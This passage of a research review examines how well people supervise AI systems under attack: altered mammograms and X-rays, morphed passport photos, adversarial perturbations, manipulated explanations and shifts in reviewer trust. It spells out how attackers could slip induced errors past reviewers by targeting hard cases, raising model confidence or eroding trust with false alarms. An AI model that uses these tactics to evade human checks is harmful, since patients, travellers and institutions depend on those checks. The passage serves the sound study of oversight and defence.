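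Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the images. It identified about 90% of the images from four of the attacks as altered, but only 29% from the attack that people also found hardest to detect. A newer model may do better, but using a model alongside human checkers adds little protection if it misses the same images they do.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

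Zhou and colleagues altered the evidence for the diagnosis itself, whereas in the studies described so far the altered image still shows the same object. They trained an image generator to add signs of cancer to mammograms of healthy women and to remove them from mammograms of women with cancer, and gave the altered mammograms to a diagnostic AI. Where the AI had classified the original correctly, it misclassified 65.5% of the mammograms with signs of cancer added and 95.5% of those with signs removed, or 69.1% overall.

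Five breast imaging specialists, whose experience ranged from less than a year to 14 years, then labelled mammograms "real", "not real" or "unsure". They did not make a diagnosis or see AI advice, so the study tests whether specialists can recognise tampering, not how well they supervise a decision aid.

The specialists first looked at 100 mammograms that they knew to be real. They then judged another 100 without knowing that these were all real too. Individual specialists recognised between 53% and 92% of the second set as real, so the possibility of fakes led one of them to doubt nearly half of the images.

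In the main test, the specialists judged 436 mammograms, half of them altered. They identified 29% to 71% of the altered images and 61% to 100% of the real ones. They then had a training session with 100 examples, each with a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two, but no explanation. Afterwards they judged 440 new mammograms, half of them altered.

| Specialist's experience | Altered images identified, before training | Altered images identified, after training | Real images identified, before training | Real images identified, after training |
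|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

We can calculate d′ from these figures, counting the few "unsure" answers about real images as false alarms. Before training, the specialist with seven years of experience had a hit rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 6%, so d′ = 0.55 + 1.55, or about 2.1. The least experienced specialist had a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 39%, so d′ = −0.15 + 0.28, or about 0.1, which is barely better than guessing.

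The specialist with 12 years of experience caught only 35% of the altered images but almost never flagged a real one as altered, and so had a d′ above 2. This person could tell altered images from real ones about as well as the best performer, but needed much stronger evidence before flagging anything. The specialist with 13 years of experience caught more altered images, 51%, but had a d′ of only about 0.4.

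Experience was not clearly linked to performance. The newest specialist did worst, but the best had only seven years of experience, and the one with 14 years caught the fewest altered images. With only five people, a moderate effect of experience could easily have gone unnoticed. Spending more time didn't obviously help either. In the main test, the newest specialist took 136 minutes and the best took 51.

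Zhou and colleagues see promise in training, and the results of the specialist with 12 years of experience support them. After training, that specialist caught many more altered images, with few extra false alarms. The others gained little or nothing. The specialist with 13 years of experience flagged more altered images but also more real ones, so d′ stayed at about 0.4. The one with 14 years caught almost no additional altered images and flagged more real ones. The least experienced specialist got worse, and ended up flagging real mammograms more often than altered ones. The study had no untrained comparison group, so tiredness or practice may explain some of these changes.

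If someone had altered one mammogram in a thousand, only about one flag in 85 would be correct, even at the best specialist's rates from the main test.

Radiologists are trained to describe a convincing tumour in a scan, not to ask whether it is real. This may be why the radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' CT study noticed so little of the tampering before anyone warned them.

The mammograms in Zhou and colleagues' study had much lower resolution than clinical ones, because image generators at the time became unstable with larger images. Two of the specialists also judged a version with even lower resolution and were somewhat more accurate overall. The researchers take this as a sign that fakes are more convincing at higher resolutions. It is unclear whether this would hold at full clinical resolution, where the fakes might be better but specialists would also have more detail to inspect.

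### X-rays from image generators

Zhou and colleagues had to build their own generator, but people can now use general-purpose image models from large AI companies. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one model from OpenAI and one from Google to make 1,280 X-rays showing four common conditions, such as pneumonia. Four radiologists judged these and 320 real X-rays one at a time. They identified 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

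The model generated half of the synthetic X-rays from a text description alone. For the other half, it also received a real X-ray of a healthy person and added the disease to it. This second method is much closer to tampering with a patient's scan. The radiologists identified 34.0% of these images as synthetic, compared with 56.1% of those made from text alone. The real X-ray supplied believable anatomy and image texture, so the model had less to generate.

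The radiologists also tended to disagree about which of the edited X-rays were synthetic, so catching a particular fake depended a great deal on who looked at it. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the edited X-rays that radiologist had missed, each next to a real X-ray with the same condition. The radiologists knew that one image in each pair was synthetic and had to say which. They chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, though individual results for the two image models ranged from 61% to 98%. Many of the images that had passed as real evidently contained detectable traces of editing. In a hospital, a radiologist would seldom have a suitable real image for comparison and would not know that one of the two images was fake.

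These detection rates fall within the range that Zhou and colleagues found for altered mammograms five years earlier. The two studies used different kinds of image and different readers, so they can't show whether progress in image generation has made fakes harder to detect. Wang and colleagues' fakes were synthetic X-rays meant to look realistic, and nobody had designed them to fool a diagnostic model or tested whether they would. Synthetic images made up 80% of the set, a far higher share than a radiologist would see at work.

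### Morphed passport photos

Border control is one of the few places where people routinely supervise an AI system that attackers have a strong reason to fool. Automated gates compare a traveller's face with the photo in the passport, and officers deal with doubtful cases. *Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) explains that modern passports are hard to forge, so criminals now try to obtain genuine passports issued to the wrong person.

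One way to alter an input is to use a face morph, a digital blend of two people's faces. *Face morphing attacks*, a study of detection by people and computers, describes how someone whose criminal record prevents them from travelling could use a morph to get a passport. An accomplice without a record applies with a photo that blends both their faces. The photo looks enough like the accomplice for the passport office to accept it. If the morph is good enough, the person with the record can then travel on the passport, because the photo resembles them too.

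The passport office and the border officer both have a chance to notice an altered photo. The passport office may have only the submitted photo, while the border officer can compare the photo with the traveller. But comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even with unaltered photos, and *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* notes that matching a photo to a live person is about as hard as matching two photos. Experience may not help much, since *Face morphing attacks* cites evidence that trained passport officers perform about as well as untrained students.

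*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested people who check identity for a living, including border guards, passport and visa staff, document examiners and face comparison experts. The researchers blended photos of people who looked alike, and specialists retouched the morphs to remove visible flaws. A commercial face recognition system gave the morphs high match scores, so they could fool the AI as well, although participants did not see the AI's decision.

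In one experiment by Godage and colleagues, 469 professionals judged whether passport-style photos were morphs, with a trustworthy photo from an automated border gate beside each one. In another, 410 professionals judged passport-style photos alone. They could zoom in and take breaks. Accuracy was the average of the share of morphs caught and the share of genuine photos accepted, so guessing would give 50%. The professionals averaged 64.1% with the trustworthy photo and 59.0% without it. A group of 103 students, who also had the trustworthy photo, scored 56.9%.

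A reference photo helped much less here than in Liu and colleagues' study, probably because the students in that study could look for any difference between an altered image and its original. A gate photo is a separate picture of the same person, so it always differs from the passport photo in lighting, expression and camera. The officer has to decide which differences come from a second face.

Accuracy also differed greatly between people, ranging from 19.75% to 99.5% with the gate photo. Face comparison experts had the highest group average, 72.6%, but their scores varied widely too. The paper reports an average of 64.7% for the 30 border guards, but it lists the same results for a mixed group of "other" professions, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

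Longer training in comparing faces or examining documents made no significant difference when participants had the gate photo. However, most of this training was not about morphs, and Godage and colleagues knew of no comprehensive programme for detecting them. They also tested morphs that had been printed and scanned, as happens in countries that accept paper photos. Printing and scanning removes many fine digital traces, but accuracy with the gate photo fell only from 64.2% to 63.4%. Perhaps the professionals were not relying much on those traces.

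Warning people about face morphs, which blend photos of two people, can help when the morphs are crude. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, as summarised by Godage and colleagues, 28 people who knew nothing about morphing judged whether two photos showed the same person. They accepted 68% of the morphs that blended two faces equally. Another 42 people learned about morphing, received tips on spotting it and could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". Their error rate on morphs was 21%. Those morphs had visible flaws. A training session brought no discernible improvement with the better morphs in *Face morphing attacks*.

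In the studies that Godage and colleagues review, experienced observers scored from about 56% to 97%, probably because the tasks and the quality of the morphs differed so much. An agency can't assume that its officers are near the top of this range, because an attacker can keep retouching a photo before submitting it. In Godage and colleagues' own study, four automated detectors were more accurate than the human observers. An agency that relies on officers alone to notice morphs may therefore be using the less accurate of two available checks.

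## Whether people can tell that the AI's answer is wrong

A reviewer who sees nothing odd about an image may still notice that the AI's answer is obviously wrong. If an invisible perturbation makes a model label a photograph of an elephant "clock", anyone who looks at both the photograph and the label will see the mistake, because a change too small to notice leaves the elephant recognizable.

Ordinary errors are often less obvious, because they tend to fall on cases that people also find difficult. Error overlap is the share of the AI's errors that are on cases the reviewer would also get wrong alone. If it is high, the reviewer can correct few of the errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suspect that overlap was high in several earlier studies, because the AI was much more accurate than the people using it.

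Suppose nine in ten cases are easy and one is hard, and a reviewer working alone correctly answers 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. An AI makes 50 ordinary errors, 40 of them on hard cases. If the reviewer works out every answer independently and overrules the AI whenever they know better, they catch about 67% of these errors. If an attacker induces errors in cases picked at random, the same reviewer catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 92%. But an attacker who picked only hard cases would reduce this to 60%, slightly below the rate for ordinary errors.

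Induced errors could be easier to catch when the reviewer and the AI tend to make mistakes on different cases, as long as the reviewer thinks independently and the attacker doesn't choose cases that people also get wrong. Two experiments, from 2017 and 2021, allow a rough comparison with ordinary errors.

### Labels that raters accepted

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed online workers photographs that an image-recognition network had got wrong according to ImageNet's official labels. Five workers saw each photograph with the network's label and said whether the label was relevant. If at least four said yes, Stock and Cisse counted the label as correct.

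The network, ResNet-101, had an official error rate of 22.69%, which fell to 9.47% under this rule. The workers therefore accepted more than half of its ordinary errors:

(22.69 − 9.47) / 22.69 = 58%

Stock and Cisse then perturbed photographs from 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which pushed the error rate up to 92.04%. The workers' answers brought it down to 76.78%:

(92.04 − 76.78) / 92.04 = 17%

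The 17% is probably a little too low. The researchers attacked only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so the 92.04% appears to include the 22.69% that it already got wrong. If so, the attack caused the other 69.35 percentage points of errors. The workers accepted 15.26 of those points, or 22.0%. Stock and Cisse report an agreement rate of 22.01% without showing how they calculated it, but they almost certainly did it this way. The fairer comparison is therefore between 58% and 22%.

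The gap is still large, but it doesn't show that people miss more ordinary errors than induced ones, because many of the answers counted as ordinary errors were valid labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one official label even if it shows several things, so a network that answers "wing" for a picture of an airliner is marked wrong, and workers who accepted that answer hadn't missed an error. If every ordinary label they accepted was valid, they caught all the real ordinary errors.

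Some induced labels were defensible too. In one example, the attacked network called a Jeep an ambulance, apparently because of a red cross in the picture. The attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success. Stock and Cisse note that pushing a network towards a very different category often takes a larger change, so their attack may have produced more near misses, and fewer obvious errors such as an elephant labelled "clock", than an attack aimed at random categories.

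The images also differed. The ordinary errors came from all 1,000 categories, while the induced ones came from only 20 categories that may have been easier or harder than average. The researchers also attacked only photographs that the network had classified correctly, which left out many of the confusing ones. This is a flaw if we want to know whether tampering itself makes an error easier to notice, but a real attacker can also induce errors in clear photographs.

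The workers accepted a larger share of ordinary errors from more accurate networks. The same calculation gives 43% for ResNet-18, the least accurate of the four networks, 44% and 52% for the two in between, and 58% for the most accurate. As a network improves, a larger share of its remaining "errors" may be faults in the official labels, and its real errors may become more believable. These networks are old and far less accurate than current systems, so the 58% is a poor guide to how people would judge a new system's errors.

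### The same people on both kinds of error

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, had the same people judge both ordinary and induced errors. Participants saw a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Before each decision, they saw a short definition of the label and three example photographs. Thirty people did this for everyday objects and 35 for dog breeds. About a third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary errors and a third were induced errors, and nobody told the participants which images had been attacked.

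| What the labels named | Correct labels rejected | Ordinary errors rejected | Induced errors rejected | d′ for ordinary errors | d′ for induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 14% | 61% | 71% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Dog breeds | 25% | 42% | 68% | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The rates for induced errors and the d′ values are calculated here from the published averages, assuming that exactly a third of the labels were induced errors. The method seems sound because it gives 75.06% for another group in the study, and the published figure is 75.07%.

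People rejected induced errors more often than ordinary ones on both tasks, and the gap was much larger for dog breeds. This may be because a network's ordinary mistakes about dogs usually involve similar breeds, which most people can't tell apart either. An attack may push the network towards a breed that looks quite different.

This is a better comparison than Stock and Cisse's because Nguyen and colleagues used the same participants and the same question for both kinds of error, and balanced both by the network's confidence. But the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the size that most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed, so people may have rejected some labels because the picture looked grainy. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that such traces would not affect anyone's decision, but did not test this.

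They also removed ordinary errors in which the network had labelled a dog as something other than a dog, since these were too easy. If the attacks produced similar labels and those stayed in the test, they would explain part of the gap for dog breeds. As in Stock and Cisse's study, some official labels were also debatable, which would lower the apparent rejection rate for ordinary errors. Such differences could easily account for the ten-point gap for everyday objects. The 26-point gap for dogs is harder to explain this way, but one study with 35 people is limited evidence.

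How often participants rejected errors depended more on the network's confidence than on the attack. For everyday objects, participants rejected 79% of ordinary errors when the network's confidence was below 30%, but only 43% when it was 80% or higher. For dog breeds, the figures were 67% and 26%. We can't tell whether people were persuaded by the score itself or whether the network was confident about images that also misled people. If the score persuaded them, an attacker could get people to accept more induced errors by making the network confident about them.

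### When the wrong answer looks right

The researchers did not choose wrong labels for their believability in either experiment. An attacker could, although how much this helps depends on whether the reviewer looks at the evidence. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, give the example of a car that misreads an altered 45 mph sign as 75. A 75 mph limit is plausible, so a driver who only glances at the dashboard has no reason to object, but one who reads the sign knows immediately that the car is wrong.

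Some reviewers look at the evidence but can't judge it without help. Someone who has never heard of a Gordon setter can tell that a photo of one is mislabelled if the label is "teapot", but not if it is "Bernese mountain dog". Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study had example photographs to look at and still rejected a quarter of the correct labels for dogs. People often use AI because they lack the expertise or the time to do the task themselves. A manager who asks an AI assistant to summarise a long contract to avoid reading it would have to read it to notice that the summary left out a clause.

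An attacker can also make the AI report that it found nothing. A reviewer can compare a wrong label with the image, but "no clot found" does not point to any part of a scan. To catch this error, a radiologist has to find the clot, as they would without the AI, and people miss many rare targets. Participants in both experiments were asked about labels for things in a picture, so the results are of little use for estimating how often people notice when an attack makes the AI leave something out.

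Everything so far also assumes that the image still shows what is really there. If someone has edited a tumour into a scan, a radiologist who reads it independently may well agree with the AI.

### Perturbations that also sway people

Even without such editing, an adversarial perturbation might push people towards the same mistake as the AI. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Some pictures had a visible perturbation of 32/255, computed to make AI models give the other answer.

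People made more mistakes on pictures with adversarial perturbations than on clean ones. This could be because noise makes a picture harder to see, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down, which hardly affected AI models. People made fewer mistakes with the flipped perturbations, although the difference was only borderline significant for pictures of snakes and spiders. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane, and they chose the attacker's answer more often than chance.

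Reviewers usually have more than 63 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues report informal evidence that the perturbations generally did not fool people who had no time limit.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested the effect with smaller perturbations and no time limit. Participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph and answered questions such as which omelette looked more like a cat. With a perturbation of only 2/255, they chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the category in the question 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time.

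With nearly 400 participants, even a two-percentage-point effect was statistically reliable, but it would rarely matter to a reviewer, who doesn't have to decide which omelette looks more like a cat. Participants made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered image, even with perturbations of 16/255. Larger perturbations may cause some errors. In a cat-or-dog test without a time limit, people were wrong 13.5% of the time with perturbations of 32/255 and 8.9% of the time when the perturbations were upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations may have covered important parts of some pictures.

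Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could guess a machine's wrong answers to several kinds of adversarial image, including abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects. When people had to choose between the network's label for a pattern and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. If people can see why a machine would call an orange blob a bagel, they may find its mistakes less absurd than one would expect.

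However, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was mostly superficial. When Zhou and Firestone's participants had 48 labels to choose from, they agreed with the network on only about 10% of images, where chance was 2%. Dujmović and colleagues then tested ten of the patterns with four labels for each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared an obvious feature with the pattern, such as its colour or shape. That is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

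People had seen that the blob was round and orange, but not that it was a bagel. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could guess the machine's answer when the perturbation was invisible. This is reassuring, because reviewers are likely to question a label that matches nothing they can see in the image.

Adversarial training, which teaches models to resist attacks, could make successful attacks rarer but harder for people to catch. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small image perturbations computed on ordinary models left people's judgements stable, while those computed on adversarially trained models could strongly change what people saw. *L-WISE* (2024) used such changes to strengthen the correct category in images and help people learn to recognise it. But if an attack on a robust model also changes what a reviewer sees, the reviewer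 may agree with the wrong answer.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) shows that robust models still do not categorize images much as people do. The researchers generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four robust models confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' labels. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while the models used to design the image predicted it 49% to 51% of the time.

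The models scored poorly partly because of the study's design. When two models disagree and a person agrees with one of them, the other is scored as wrong, so the four models had to average about 50%. A fairer test involved 17 other robust models that were not used to create the images. On average, they agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

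Even robust models therefore seem to make many mistakes that people do not, and a reviewer could notice these. But Reznik and colleagues looked for images that would provoke disagreement, so the gap may be a different size for ordinary photographs or for attacks on them. Their participants also judged the images without seeing a model's answer, which removes the main source of automation bias.

### Explanations for wrong answers

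Many AI systems give reasons for their answers. In several experiments, such reasons made people more willing to accept a wrong answer, although in principle they should help a reviewer notice when the reasoning makes no sense.

Stock and Cisse repeated their test of induced errors with explanations. Instead of the whole photograph, workers saw only the parts that had most influenced the network's answer. Their agreement with the induced labels rose from 22.01% to 30.80%. Stock and Cisse say this mitigates the effect of the attack, because more of the network's answers seemed reasonable to users. For a security check, the result is worse, because workers accepted more of the answers that an attacker had caused.

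The researchers' view makes sense for some of the images. In one, the explanation drew attention to a tripod that was really there, but in others, removing the surroundings made a wrong label, such as "honeycomb", look believable. Reviewers normally see the explanation next to the full image, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the full photograph and added different explanations for different groups. One group saw three similar photographs from the network's training data, all in the category it had named. For everyday objects, these photographs raised the rejection rate for induced errors from about 71% to 75%. For dog breeds, they lowered that rate from about 68% to 58%, and the rate for ordinary errors from 42% to 33%. Most people can see that a bird doesn't match three pictures of a different bird with bright blue and orange feathers, but they can't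 tell two nearly identical dog breeds apart, so the extra pictures looked like confirmation.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern in text tasks where the AI made only ordinary errors. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation.

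For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, and explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For the book reviews, people did about 5% better on the AI's errors when they saw an explanation. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge these reviews correctly without help. After noticing a few obvious mistakes, participants may have stopped accepting the AI's answers without checking them.

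Explanations did the least harm where people could easily have found the right answer themselves, which fits the idea of error overlap. But the participants also learned after every question whether they had been right, which would have helped them recognise an unreliable AI. A reviewer at work may wait months for that feedback or never get it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried adding the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. People followed the AI less often when they saw both cases, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. Making reviewers more doubtful is not enough if they still can't work out the right answer. The method also wouldn't help if an adversary induced an error that the AI was confident in, because the reviewer would see only the case for the wrong answer.

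An attacker may also be able to alter the AI's explanation of its answer. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) found that manipulated explanations shifted people's decisions and that people generally noticed nothing wrong with them. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 people, found that participants trusted wrong answers with manipulated explanations almost as much as correct answers with honest ones.

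## How trust in the AI changes when errors repeat

Many reviewers work with the same AI for months or years, and its past answers affect how closely they check the next one. Repeated induced errors may make them distrust the AI, which would make further errors easier to stop but could also lead them to ignore a system that is usually right. Most of the experiments below used ordinary errors or errors the researchers scripted, and none compared people's trust after induced errors with their trust after equally bad ordinary ones.

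### Results from people and AI working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People helped by an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, roughly the gap between the two averages in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

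*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers published in October 2026, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, almost all the papers were different from those in the first analysis, so the agreement between the two analyses is fairly good evidence.

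In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same set-up for both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
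|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, people can probably limit the damage from an attack on a task they do well themselves. The people who needed the AI most, such as those reading hotel reviews, would be the least able to tell that it had gone wrong. But these results are averages over whole experiments, so they don't show how quickly people adjust when a reliable AI suddenly becomes unreliable.

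### Trust as a count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model of how trust changes with experience. It treats trust as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), which follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over that range. In a simple version, the two parameters of the distribution are:

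α = 1 + w_s·n_s

β = 1 + w_f·n_f

Here n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures the person has observed, and w_s and w_f are the weights given to each success and failure. Mean trust is α / (α + β), so it starts at 0.5, before the person has observed any successes or failures.

Suppose a reviewer has seen 20 successes and then one failure, and a failure counts twice as much as a success (w_s = 1, w_f = 2). Then α is 21 and β is 3, and the failure has lowered mean trust from 21/22, or about 0.955, to 21/24, or 0.875. After only two successes, the same failure would have lowered trust from 0.75 to 0.5. After 200 successes, it would have lowered it from 0.995 to 0.985.

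In this model, a long record of success makes people slow to notice a later change in reliability. If the AI starts getting every case wrong, mean trust falls to 0.5 after 10 failures for a reviewer who has seen 20 successes, and after 100 failures for one who has seen 200. Trust falls even more slowly if only some answers are wrong. After 200 successes and then 100 cases that include 10 errors, mean trust is still 0.93.

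This slow response is sensible if the AI's reliability never changes, because a case from last year is then as informative as one from today. Guo and Yang explicitly assume constant reliability, but an attack can change it. A reviewer who counted only recent errors would notice the change much sooner. If an AI is normally wrong in 1% of cases, the chance of three or more errors in 50 cases is about 1.4%, but it rises to about 89% if an attack raises the error rate to 10%.

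A reviewer who accepts an induced error and never finds out will probably remember it as a success. If ten such errors follow the 20 successes, mean trust rises from 0.955 to 0.969.

Guo and Yang tested their full model, which also allows for different starting levels of trust, on data from 39 people. They had supervised four simulated drones that looked for threats, and had rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was better than two older models. For most people, failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. But some people's trust swung up and down in a way the model could not predict, and four reported very low trust almost throughout. Participants learned the results immediately, and the experiment took about an hour, so the model may be less accurate for a reviewer's trust over several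 months.

More recent evidence suggests that trust changes less smoothly than the formula implies. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI to help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, their estimate did not change. When it did, the change was on average close to the correct size under a similar Beta model.

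People were more likely to change their estimate when the result differed a lot from what they had expected, so an obvious error by a trusted AI may have more effect than expected from the formula. Biswas and colleagues also could not tell whether people who kept the same estimate had learned nothing or had rounded a small change to zero.

### Early, late and clustered errors

In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect final trust. A failure on the first day lowers trust more at the time than one on the last day, but both totals are the same at the end. Order does seem to matter for real people, although studies disagree about how.

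*When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that a serious error by a predictive algorithm caused a large, lasting drop in people's reliance on it if they had only just started using it. An error after long use caused a smaller, temporary drop. The timing of the error mattered little when people had more control over how to use the predictions. Consistent with the effect of early errors, students in a study by Manzey and colleagues rarely followed a wrong diagnosis if the aid had already given them one at the start of the session.

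Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that late errors could reduce trust more than early ones. They asked 364 people to act as either military security operators or social media moderators and showed them an AI's labels for 14 images. The AI made one mistake or none, and every mistake was a false alarm. Trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last, averaging 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when the last mistake was mild. The effect was statistically significant only for the military role. Some participants who saw an early mistake said they had forgiven it because the AI got everything else right.

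These results may conflict less than they seem to. Freel and colleagues asked about trust after the last image, so people who saw a late mistake had no chance to regain their trust. Trust might fall sharply after a late mistake but soon recover. If so, a reviewer who catches an induced error will be careful for a while, then relax, possibly while the attacker still has access to the system.

Several errors in a row can have a longer effect on trust. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game in which people saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. The questions were about invented facts, so the score was the only clue to whether an answer was right. Participants judged each answer, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the truth. For one group, the AI gave ten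 normal answers, then five wrong ones with high confidence, then 45 normal ones. This group bet about 5 cents on average, while a group that saw only normal answers bet about 7.

Bets fell further as the number of confident errors rose from one to five, but more than five did not lower them any more, and a single error had no significant effect. The five errors also made people worse at telling when the AI was right, so distrust did not make them better at catching errors. Their judgements were correct 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the other group.

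Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test the effect of spreading the same number of errors over the session. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) did test the effect of spacing, but it measured trust by AI models rather than by people. For two of Anthropic's Claude models, two failures in a row damaged trust in a partner more than two that were far apart, though people may react differently.

An attacker can induce errors on easy cases, which might especially alarm supervisors. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes a field experiment in which people asked a chatbot for parenting advice. Equally uninformative answers reduced trust more when they seemed less reasonable to a person, and they also made people less likely to keep using the chatbot.

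A preregistered experiment with 577 people did not find a clear effect of this kind. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed each person an AI's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Average bids did not differ significantly between people who saw failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw failures on complex ones (25 cents). This may be because a failed simple diagram is less shocking than absurd advice about a child.

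Participants bid an average of 27 cents after one failure in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Five times as many failures therefore lowered bids by less than a quarter. The right bids are hard to determine because success also depended on the participants' own instructions to the AI.

### Finding out who was right

In most of these experiments, participants quickly learned whether the AI had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without this feedback. Participants answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

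| Did participants see the correct answer after each conversation? | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been right | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people could not use the chatbot's record to judge whether to trust it. With feedback, they learned to do so within a few conversations, although the chatbot that had always been wrong still persuaded them about a fifth of the time. Jones and colleagues also found that people tended to rely heavily on a good chatbot from the start, rather than slowly coming to trust it, and to rely on it less only when they had evidence of mistakes.

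The questions were hard, which probably made feedback more important. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. A translator who knows both languages can spot an AI's mistranslation without being told, but a loan officer may have to wait years to find out whether an applicant whom the AI called safe repays the loan. When errors take that long to discover, an attacker could induce many of them before anyone's trust began to fall.

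Even immediate feedback may not lead people to distrust a compromised AI in time to prevent harm. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) compromised the AI assistant of 25 three-person teams in a trivia game. The teams saw the correct answer after every question, but their scores fell, and they came to distrust the assistant only after it had done significant harm.

### When lost trust is what the attacker wants

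Repeated errors can expose an attack, which is a problem for an attacker who needs many wrong answers to be accepted. But some attackers may want people to notice the errors. For example, if a company uses an AI to detect fraudulent payments, a fraudster could trigger obvious false alarms so that staff stop believing its warnings.

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied such attacks with 225 people. Once the AI had gone back to giving correct answers, people relied on it less after some attacks than after others. The study had no comparison group without attacks, so it does not show how much reliance fell overall.

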